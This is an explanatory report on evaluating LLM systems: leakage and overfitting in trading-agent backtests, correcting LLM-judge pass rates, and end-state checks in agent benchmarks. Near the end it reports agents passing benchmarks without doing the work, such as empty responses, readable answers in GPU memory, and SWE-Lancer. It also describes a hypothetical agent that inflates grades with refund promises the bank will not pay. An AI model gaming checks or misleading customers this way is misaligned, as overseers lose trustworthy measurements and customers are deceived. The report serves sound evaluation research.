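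In trading, a careless join between two tables is enough to leak future information into a backtest. US markets close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their results a few minutes later. If an analyst matches headlines to prices by calendar date, a 16:05 headline is paired with the 16:00 price, and the simulated trader buys before the news is published. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and shorts it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when headlines were matched by date. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when headlines were released at their true times and trades were made at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

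Wang also built a test for this kind of fault. It replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and replays the agent's recorded replies. Everything the agent saw up to that day should stay the same. The test caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen days were days the agent traded. When the days were set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

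### Why a fall after the cutoff proves little

The obvious check for memorisation is to compare results before and after the training cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published designs for trading agents on GPT-4o. They compared the agents' results in the second and third quarters of 2021, which the model's training data covered, with those in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which it did not. The market rose by similar amounts, 13.79% and 13.35%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Their Sharpe ratios (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns) were 51% to 62% lower. Li and colleagues concluded that the agents had been relying on memorised history.

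Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a before-and-after comparison of scores can't establish leakage. They scored five flagship models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, so the before-and-after check would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage.

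They explain that a backtest score mixes skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the analyst wants to measure. Recency is legitimate background knowledge, which a model has more of for events a month after its training cutoff than for events a year after. Leakage is knowledge of the outcomes. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff date, so either can make scores fall after it.

To see why more data does not help, let *g* be the time from the cutoff to the day a question resolves, negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. Then

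m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

where m(g) is the average loss in the backtest, m₀(g) is the loss the model would have had using legitimate information only, and L(g) is the reduction due to leakage. After the cutoff, L is zero. Before it, the analyst sees only the difference. If the measured loss is 0.15, the honest loss may also be 0.15, with no leakage, or it may be 0.25, with leakage worth 0.10. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so the scores are consistent with any leakage from 0 to 0.85. More questions would make the 0.15 more precise and leave that range as wide as before, much as more loan records could not reveal what rejected applicants would have done. Steady scores across the cutoff don't show that a backtest is clean either, because leakage can offset a real difference in difficulty or knowledge.

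Small amounts of leakage matter more than one might expect. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P₀ + w × Y

Here P₀ is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. Squaring it gives a loss of (1 − w)² times the honest loss, so leakage removes a fraction

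1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

of the honest loss. Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens. The honest loss is 0.36. With *w* at 0.5 the forecast becomes 70% and the loss 0.09, so half the leaked signal produces 75% of the inflation that full memorisation would. With *w* at 0.3, the figure is 51%. In absolute terms, leakage helps most on events that surprised people, which are also the ones where a good score looks most impressive.

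The 51% to 62% drop in *Profit Mirage* therefore doesn't measure the size of the leakage, or even prove that there was any. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so by the second half of 2024 its knowledge of every company was nine to fourteen months old. The two periods had similar market returns, but picking stocks may not have been equally hard in both. Six months is also very short for estimating a Sharpe ratio. In the leaderboard entries that Wang started from, each covering most of a year, the typical 95% interval was 3.9 units wide. All five agents did worse in the later period, but they used the same model in the same market, so they are not five independent results.

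Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and two other models scored 85% to 93% on questions about past prices and market moves, so the agents could have drawn on this knowledge. When the researchers altered prices and news in the agents' inputs, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. That suggests the agents relied little on their inputs, perhaps because they remembered the period, though an agent that habitually buys would also make the same predictions when its inputs changed. Leakage remains a plausible explanation for the drop, but how much of the drop it accounts for is unknown.

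### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

To determine what the model's loss before the cutoff would have been if it had not already read the outcomes, the analyst needs something beyond the scores. Zhang and Stadie propose two options.

Regression discontinuity compares questions that resolved just before the model's training cutoff with questions that resolved just after it. Without leakage, the model's loss should change gradually with the resolution date. Memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in loss there indicates leakage. The method needs an accurate cutoff date and many questions close to it, and it measures leakage only around that date.

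A clean control is a second model that cannot have memorised any of the outcomes, for instance because its training ended before all of them. If its legitimate knowledge ages in the same way, its change in loss shows how much of the target's change is due to recency:

leakage = (target's loss after − before) − (control's loss after − before)

If the target's loss rises by 0.06 and the control's by 0.04, the leakage is 0.02, which the analyst adds to the target's measured loss before the cutoff. The control must be well matched to the target. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control for a recent Qwen model, the estimate rose to 0.055, while a better-matched control showed no significant leakage. Finding a suitable control would be a serious obstacle to correcting the results in *Profit Mirage*, because a clean control for 2021 would need training data that end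 by early that year, and models of that age would probably be too weak to run the agents.

To check the methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained one copy of a model on news-style documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, and another copy on the same documents with the outcomes removed. Leakage lowered the loss by about 0.01 after one document per question, 0.04 after sixteen and 0.063 after sixty-four. At the artificial cutoff, the loss jumped by 0.052 in the first copy and by 0.012 in the second. The method therefore detected the leak, but the average true inflation on the affected questions was only 0.024. Much of the rest of the first copy's jump arose because most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made that copy lean towards "no" and worsened its later forecasts. A jump is therefore better evidence that leakage exists than of how much to correct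 the score.

Results for real models are mixed. In comparisons with models from other vendors, none of four flagships showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. GPT-5.5 did show a jump when compared with archived live forecasts from older models in its family. That jump was 0.078, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124, but the comparison had only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff. The negative results are weak evidence that the models are uncontaminated, because the tests could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11. In the planted experiment, sixteen documents stating the answer to each question produced a jump too small for these tests to detect reliably.

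### Hiding or removing what the model knows

Another approach is to hide the company and date from the model. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced stock tickers and calendar dates with aliases in a simulation of the Chinese market. They tested the aliases by asking ten leading models to identify the stock and date in 200 masked cases. Even with five guesses at the stock and a week's leeway on the date, the best model got both right only 1.5% of the time.

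This is a good result, but the agents in that simulation saw only prices and figures computed from them, and text is harder to disguise. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, cites research in which models worked out masked company names and dates from small clues. Masking also changes the task. In another experiment the survey describes, hiding company names in headlines improved GPT-3.5's simulated returns within its training period, apparently because the model's general knowledge of the companies had interfered. The difference between masked and unmasked results therefore reflects more than leakage.

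A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test period. If the text is dated correctly, nothing from the test period can leak in through training. But the existing models of this kind are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and all scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. A bank would learn little about a large commercial model from testing one of these.

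Models trained with a date limit can still provide a rough bound. Ren and colleagues describe a trading strategy that reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 with one such model, and 1.53 and 1.76 with two models trained without a date limit. These results imply that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The true share could be higher, because the unrestricted models may also have been better at the task.

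### Profits without skill

Even a backtest without leakage can mislead if the analyst looks only at returns. An agent that holds shares in a rising market makes money whether or not it can choose between them. Wang separated the two with a standard regression of each day's return above the risk-free rate:

return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The *b* terms measure the agent's exposure to the whole market and to three common investing styles. Alpha, the usual estimate of skill, is the average return that these exposures don't explain.

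Wang tested trading agents built on six models from four vendors in a 2026 rally, the 2022 bear market, and the 2020 crash and rebound. The agents could trade 56 large US stocks about once a week, with realistic costs and correctly timed news. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and in the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. The agents' picks did about as well as random stocks from the same sector on the same day. Removing the headlines did not measurably change the agents' returns.

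A single run could hardly have shown a significant alpha. The standard error was about 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of roughly 14% would have been significant, and two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. The average alpha over all runs is much stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which suggests that these models had little or no skill. They were small and mid-size, however, and larger ones might do better. Zhu and colleagues tested ten leading models on masked Chinese data from January 2024 to April 2026, and returns again came mostly from market and style exposure. Stock selection added roughly nothing for one model and lost money for the other nine.

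Wang's results also show that a model can remember a period without using that memory in a particular task. The 2020 and 2022 periods fall before every model's cutoff, so leakage could have helped. When asked without any data how individual stocks had moved during 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.69 with their actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its cutoff. Yet its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' real names. A memory test can therefore show that a backtest is at risk, but the effect on the score needs to be measured separately.

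Published studies rarely allow readers to check any of this. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 papers for six threats to validity: the timing of information, model memory, the choice of assets, trading costs, the selection of the best configuration, and coverage of different market conditions. No paper fully reported how it dealt with any of the first five. Of the 16 papers for which model memory was relevant, 11 did not mention it. Xu and colleagues chose the papers by hand, so these counts don't estimate rates for the whole field, and poor reporting doesn't prove that the results were wrong.

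### The best of many backtests

Backtest overfitting inflates results when someone tries many strategies on the same past data and reports the best. This can happen without leakage. A developer who tries four prompts with three memory settings has twelve versions to choose from, and one of them will look good by luck. An agent that invents and tests its own strategies can try a hundred before anyone sees a result.

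The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this by asking whether the winner beats what luck would produce. If all *N* strategies are worthless and their measured Sharpe ratios have standard deviation σ, the best one should reach about

σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve, γ is about 0.577 and *e* about 2.718. For 10 strategies this comes to 1.57σ and for 100 to 2.53σ. With σ at 0.5, the best of 100 worthless strategies would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3, which many investors would find attractive. The correction works only if someone has counted every attempt, including the abandoned ones. Xu and colleagues found no paper that had applied it or a similar adjustment.

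Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records each strategy as a language model tries it. Two leading models searched for strategies in US stocks and exchange-traded funds, with up to 100 attempts per search, and none of the strategies they found passed the tests. Simple passive portfolios did pass, so the tests were not impossible.

Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every test for overfitting. These tests check whether a result is too good to be luck. Leakage produces good results that aren't due to luck, so correcting for the number of attempts doesn't detect it.

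### Live tests

The cleanest solution is to record each forecast or trade before its outcome occurs and score it afterwards. This rules out memorised answers, updated web pages and questions chosen with hindsight. The public benchmark ForecastBench does this for forecasts, and several live arenas do it for trading agents. A bank that wants a language model to estimate default probabilities could store dated estimates for current borrowers, without acting on them, and score them a year later.

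Even then, Paleka and colleagues point out, a model can copy the odds on a public prediction market and appear to match human forecasters. It can also gamble when many questions depend on one event. A forecaster who treats one side's victory in an election as certain, and answers every related question accordingly, has about an even chance of a very high score, and so is more likely to top a ranking than someone who gives honest probabilities. Xu and colleagues note that two of the live trading benchmarks leave out transaction fees.

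The larger problem is that nobody can rerun a live test after fixing a fault, or add a new model to one that has ended. Two models can be compared only if they ran over the same days, and a test of a few weeks covers only one kind of market.

Live evidence also accumulates slowly. The standard error in Wang's runs was 7.2 points after about a year. Under the usual assumption that it shrinks with the square root of time, an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years of trading before that alpha was twice its standard error. Running many agents at once would help less than it seems, since they all face the same market. Testing forecasts is faster because one model can answer hundreds of separate questions in a few months, though long-range questions still can't be scored until the events happen.

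## Graders in place of ground truth

No later event will show whether a letter about a refund was clear, accurate and fair, so it needs a grader. The grader may be a person, such as a compliance officer who reads a sample of letters, or a language model, called a judge, that grades another system's outputs. Both usually follow a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "gives the correct amount" and "explains how to appeal".

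A judge receives the customer's request, the letter and the rubric, and returns a verdict. It can score one letter at a time or pick the better of two. Comparing pairs reveals finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores avoid that problem but are more likely to shift when the judge's underlying model changes, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) noted. Some newer judges, surveyed in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), also run explicit checks before they decide.

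Firms use judges mainly because expert graders are slow and expensive. Human panels are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had human evaluators grade language models on executive decisions, acknowledges that a second panel would have produced different numbers. Adding newer models gets harder as the organisers lose access to the original experts.

### What a grade measures

A grade is a surrogate, a quick or cheap measurement used in place of the outcome of interest. The bank wants customers to understand their letters and receive the money they are owed. A panel's grade substitutes for that outcome, and a judge's grade substitutes for the panel's. The usual test of a judge measures how often it agrees with human raters, so it checks only the second substitution. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an early test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than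 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

Sometimes humans have scored only a minority of the cases used to test a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared judges with reference scores on 54 code-quality cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. For those 39, the agreement figures measure how well one model matches another.

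Judges have other known faults. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that a judge's scores varied between runs, in the worst case almost arbitrarily. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reviews earlier research showing that judges favor longer answers and answers with lists regardless of quality, rate their own outputs more highly, and are affected by the order of the options. A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. On one benchmark described in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, GPT-4 graded on a ten-point scale but could reliably separate only three levels of quality.

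A judge that usually agrees with experts can also give a wrong pass rate. If it agrees with them on 85% of letters, all the disagreements might go the same way, which would make the pass rate wrong by 15 points. The judge might overstate one system's pass rate and understate another's. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, such a judge can reliably rank two systems only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

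A judge's errors can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A answers those 80 and five others correctly, for a true score of 85. System B answers those 80 and 15 others correctly, for a true score of 95. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, and B scores 85 because it shares only five.

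### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Most evaluation pipelines treat a judge's verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). If the bank knows how often the judge errs, it can do better. Sensitivity is the share of good letters that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad letters that it fails. The observed pass rate includes good letters rightly passed and bad letters wrongly passed:

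observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which dates from 1978, to language-model judges. Suppose a judge passes 85% of the refund letters, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50. The share of letters that are actually good is then 0.35 / 0.45, or about 78%. Of every 1,000 letters, 778 are good and the judge passes 739 of them. It also passes 111 of the 222 bad ones, for a total of 850.

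Raw pass rates also understate the differences between systems. With these error rates, a real improvement of 10 points raises the observed rate by only 4.5 points. The raw rate is too high when a system's true rate is below about 91%, and too low when it is above that.

### Uncertainty about the error rates

The bank has to estimate the judge's error rates from letters that people have also graded, and this adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

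[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate on the *n* letters the judge graded, and *t* is the corrected rate. The specificity s₀ is estimated from m₀ letters that people graded as bad, and the sensitivity s₁ from m₁ letters that they graded as good. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more letters, but the other two shrink only when people grade more letters.

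Suppose the judge grades 10,000 letters, and people have graded 100 good and 100 bad ones to measure its errors. A 95% interval from the raw verdicts runs from 84.3% to 85.7%, which is narrow but far from the true 78%. The corrected interval runs from about 69% to 87%. Even with unlimited judged letters, the margin would be almost 9 points either way. The divisor here is 0.45, but for a judge little better than chance it might be 0.05, which would multiply every error in the inputs by 20.

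Lee and colleagues tested the method, with a small adjustment for small samples, in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates. Intervals from raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, the corrected intervals were also reliable but 18 to 27 points wide.

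The bank might do better without the judge. If people graded 200 randomly chosen new letters, their pass rate would have a margin of error of only 5.8 points. The correction uses its 200 human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of the letters' quality. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both before the corrected rate can be more precise than human grades alone. At 95%, the corrected rate is more precise whenever the true pass rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

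### Combining a judge with trusted labels

A trusted label is a costly verdict that the evaluator accepts as the standard, such as an expert's grade or a measured result. Prediction-powered inference uses a few trusted labels to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts that error from the judge's average on many cases:

estimate = judge's mean on many cases + mean of (trusted label − judge's grade) on the labelled cases

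Suppose the judge again passes 85% of 10,000 letters. On a random sample of 200 other letters, the judge passes 170 and experts pass 156. The judge's pass rate is therefore 7 points too high, and subtracting this from 85% gives an estimate of 78%. The bank doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the method also works for scores other than pass or fail.

The estimate's variance is the sum of two terms: the variance of the judge's grades divided by the number of judged cases, and the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of labelled cases. When the judge is poor, this sum can exceed the variance of an estimate from the labels alone. A refined version therefore weights the judge's contribution. With the best weight, using the judge never increases the variance, though it may not reduce it much.

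| Use of 200 expert grades and a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.50 | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the experts and report the judge's raw rate on 10,000 letters | 85% | ±0.7 points |
| Correct the judge's rate, using 100 good and 100 bad letters | 78% | ±9.0 points |
| Ignore the judge and report the experts' pass rate | 78% | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 78% | ±5.3 points |
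| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 78% | ±4.9 points |

The only wrong estimate has the narrowest margin of error. This judge agrees with the experts on 85% of letters, but its 10,000 verdicts reduce the experts' margin of error by less than one point.

### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues proved how much a judge can help. With unlimited judged cases, *n* trusted labels are worth at most

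n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. For the refund letters ρ² is about 0.27, so 200 labels do the work of about 275.

When the judge is no better than the system it grades, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. For example, a system might get 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge might agree with the experts on 90 of the 100. In a favourable case, the judge fails all 10 bad answers but also 10 good ones, so only half of the answers it fails are bad. Its ρ² is then 0.44, and each trusted label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the experts on 90, but it would not reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

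The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Both the trusted labels and the judge's verdicts are pass or fail.
- The estimate must be correct on average, whatever errors the judge makes.
- Evaluators choose the labelled cases at random and don't model which kinds of case the judge gets wrong.
- The judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds.

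Dorner and colleagues also proved a version of the limit for judges that give graded scores, though only for prediction-powered inference. In their tests of leading models, labelling a set number of cases of each type, instead of a purely random sample, rarely avoided the limit.

The last assumption is the easiest to avoid, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. But few judges get near the maximum. The refund judge makes about two thirds as many mistakes as the agent, which would allow a saving of up to a factor of three, but the actual saving is a factor of 1.4. On two standard benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models graded a much weaker one. Those models date from 2024 or earlier,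 and both judges and the systems they grade have improved since.

### Reusing labels for several systems

A bank with five versions of its agent could calibrate the judge on one version and use the result for all of them. This can reduce the number of labels needed by far more than half, but it requires assuming that the judge errs in the same way on every version, an assumption that Dorner and colleagues don't make.

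Suppose two versions both write good letters 78% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.50 for the first and 0.40 for the second, because the second's bad letters are more polished. If the bank corrects both scores with the first version's error rates, the second appears to score 83%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest bias remaining after correction can make the worse one look better. It recommends using the same calibration for different systems only with a stated justification, and reporting how much the judge's error rates differ between them.

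Old labels cause a similar problem. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that people have often graded an earlier model than the one under evaluation. Prediction-powered inference is then biased unless the judge's average error is the same for both models. If only 50% of the old version's letters were good, the refund judge would have overstated that share by 22.5 points. Subtracting 22.5 points from the judge's 85% for the new version gives 62.5%, far below the true 78%. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 78% because it allows the share of good letters to change, but it fails if the new version's mistakes are harder for the judge to spot.

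Xiang and colleagues propose giving more weight to labelled responses whose meaning is close to the new model's. This method had the lowest error in their simulations, but it could still fail if the judge makes different errors on similar-looking responses.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, test whether a calibration carries over instead of assuming it. Their procedure has four steps:

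1. The judge scores responses from every system.
2. A small random share of one system's responses also gets trusted labels. From these, the analyst fits a curve that converts each judge score into an expected trusted score. It can also take account of response length, since judges tend to favour long answers.
3. The analyst applies the curve to the other systems and averages the results. The interval comes from refitting the curve on many random resamples of the data, so it includes uncertainty about the curve itself.
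4. An audit collects some trusted labels for each of the other systems, typically 50 to 200, and tests whether the average difference between the trusted and predicted scores is zero. If it isn't, the analyst recalibrates or declines to report a score for that system.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The five policies were a Llama model, an identical copy, the same model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted labels.

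The 95% intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions. Intervals from the full procedure, which accounts for uncertainty in the calibration, contained it about 95% of the time. Intervals that treated the fitted calibration curve as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time.

The procedure ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly using trusted labels on 5% of one policy's responses, or about 250 labels. This cost $4.05, excluding audits, compared with $55 for labelling everything. Averaged over all sample sizes and label shares, the procedure ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

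The rankings are less impressive than they look, because raw judge scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly on average, and four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful policy, which should be easy to place last. Calibration improved the scores themselves much more, reducing their typical error by about 70%.

The audit passed three policies and flagged the unhelpful one, whose predicted score was 31 points too high on a 100-point scale. An error that large is easy to detect. But if the errors for individual responses had a standard deviation of 20 points, an audit with 100 labels would have a standard error of 2 points and would usually miss a 2-point bias. Two competing versions of a refund agent might well differ by less than that.

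Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the sensitivity and specificity formula on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Their method had a margin of 1.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the formula, mainly because reducing a score to pass or fail discards information. But when the share of wins in the calibration data was very different from that in the test data, their estimates were off by up to 14 points, while the formula's average error stayed below one point. A bank that can sample its calibration cases from current traffic should generally prefer their fitted curve, but the formula may be safer if the labels are old.

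### When the standard is another model

GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the "true" values in the main experiment are GPT-5's average scores. The results therefore show that a cheap judge's scores can predict an expensive judge's scores with reliable error margins, but not that either judge can predict what users or experts would think. If both OpenAI models favoured long answers, the calibration would preserve that bias and the audit would miss it.

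A smaller experiment by Landesberg and Narayan used programming tasks, where automatic tests showed whether the code worked. GPT-4o-mini's calibrated scores for its own code were 6.5 points too high. The audit could detect this because its labels came from running the code rather than from a model.

The bank should therefore take its trusted labels from its own experts or, better, from measured results such as successful appeals. Results take longer to arrive but are closer to what the bank cares about. The bank should also repeat the audit over time, since a vendor's update to the judge or the agent can change how grades relate to outcomes.

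A judge whose grades have tracked results well can still give the worse of two systems a higher grade. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the surrogate (here, the grade) but harms the outcome, even though the two are positively correlated. Suppose warmer letters have so far received higher grades and led to fewer complaints. A new version of the agent writes even warmer letters, partly by promising refunds that the bank won't pay. Its grades rise, but complaints also rise, so the earlier correlation no longer holds.

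### When competent raters disagree

All the corrections above assume that each case has one correct label. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or follow a fixed rule for settling disagreements. But careful raters can reasonably disagree on many questions about text, because the request may lack context or the rubric may leave a word such as "fair" undefined.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual practice of making each rater pick one answer hides this problem. Suppose 100 raters say whether a letter is fair, and 70 answer yes and 30 no. Every rater may think only their own answer is right. Or 40 may think only "yes" is right, while the other 60 think either answer is reasonable and split evenly. The votes are the same in both cases, but if the bank's policy is to block letters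 that at least half of raters think could reasonably be called unfair, it should send the letter in the first case and block it in the second. Adding more raters wouldn't tell the two cases apart, because the votes don't show whether each rater would also have accepted the other answer.

This affects which judge a firm chooses, because judges settle such cases differently from people and from one another. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge selected by its agreement with single-answer ratings could perform up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the work, the usual method ranked the best of eight judges second from last. However, the datasets didn't record which answers human raters would have accepted, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions. Their figures therefore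 show how large the problem can be, not how large it usually is.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing ambiguity where possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where ambiguity remains, raters can mark every answer they consider acceptable, and the evaluator can compare the judge's ratings with those sets. If a firm already has single-answer ratings, it can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset of items and use the pairs to estimate the acceptable answers for the rest. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as a complete set.

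The bank still has to decide how much disagreement among raters to tolerate. With the same letters and raters, the pass rate might be 78% if one rater in five objecting is enough to fail a letter, and 90% if it takes a majority. The bank should set that rule before it measures the judge's errors, because changing the rule changes which verdicts count as errors.

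## Checking the state an agent leaves behind

An agent's work often leaves a record that a program can check. After a refund request, for example, it can confirm whether the money is back on the customer's card. An end-state check automatically tests the state of an agent's environment, such as a database or code base, after the agent finishes. The tester puts a copy of the environment into a known state, lets the agent work on a task, and compares the final state with a specification.

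Checking the final state suits agents because they can reach the right result by many routes. But someone has to work out that result in advance, so the check works only on prepared cases, not live requests. The tester also decides the facts of each case, and so knows whether a simulated customer's claim is true, which a real bank may never find out.

### A return and a bug fix

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains tests of this kind for an online shop and an airline. The agent receives the company's written policy, along with tools to read and change the company's database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see.

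In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know the savings either way. The correct result is a single change to the database, which returns the bottle and refunds her credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

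reward = (database matches: 1 or 0) × (required figures appear: 1 or 0)

The agent can look things up in any order and word its messages as it likes.

The design requires each task to have exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' scripts until they saw no ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find faulty tasks. A bank whose rules sometimes allow either a refund or a request for a receipt would have to list every acceptable final state.

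For software, the specification is a set of tests. The SWE-bench benchmark, released in 2023, uses problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and check that the agent hasn't broken anything they cover. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

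### Success on every attempt

Because agents behave randomly, one success doesn't mean the next attempt will succeed. Yao and colleagues defined pass^k as the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of them does. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit a bank issuing refunds, because the bank can't refund a customer several times and keep only the best attempt.

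If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is p^k. At 90% per attempt, the chance of eight successes is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

An agent with an average success rate of 90% can also have a pass^8 well above 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The 43% is the minimum, reached when every task is equally hard. The difference matters to a bank because its staff can handle the kinds of request that always fail, while random failures could affect anyone. Real agents are somewhere in between. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 four times on each τ-bench shop task. It succeeded on 79% of attempts and had a pass^4 of 58%, compared with the 39% expected if all tasks were equally hard.

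To estimate pass^k for one task from *n* runs with *c* successes, Yao and colleagues use

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but that shortcut is too high on average. An estimate from ten runs of one task is very rough either way, so it is the average over many tasks that is useful.

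### Passing without doing the work

Some τ-bench tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the correct final database is the same as the original. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

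A bank could easily repeat this mistake. If the correct response in 40% of its test cases is to refuse a claim, an agent that crashes on every request scores 40%. The bank can detect the problem by running a do-nothing agent first, and fix it by also requiring a correct explanation of the refusal.

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers two questions: whether a task is solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and whether a positive result means the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws on the first question and seven on the second. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, without completing any task. KernelBench, also in the ten, left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

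For checks on a database, the checklist has three rules:

- Accept every state that a successful agent could produce.
- Check the parts of the state that the task should leave alone, as well as the parts it should change.
- Make the required change complex enough that a trivial edit can't match it.

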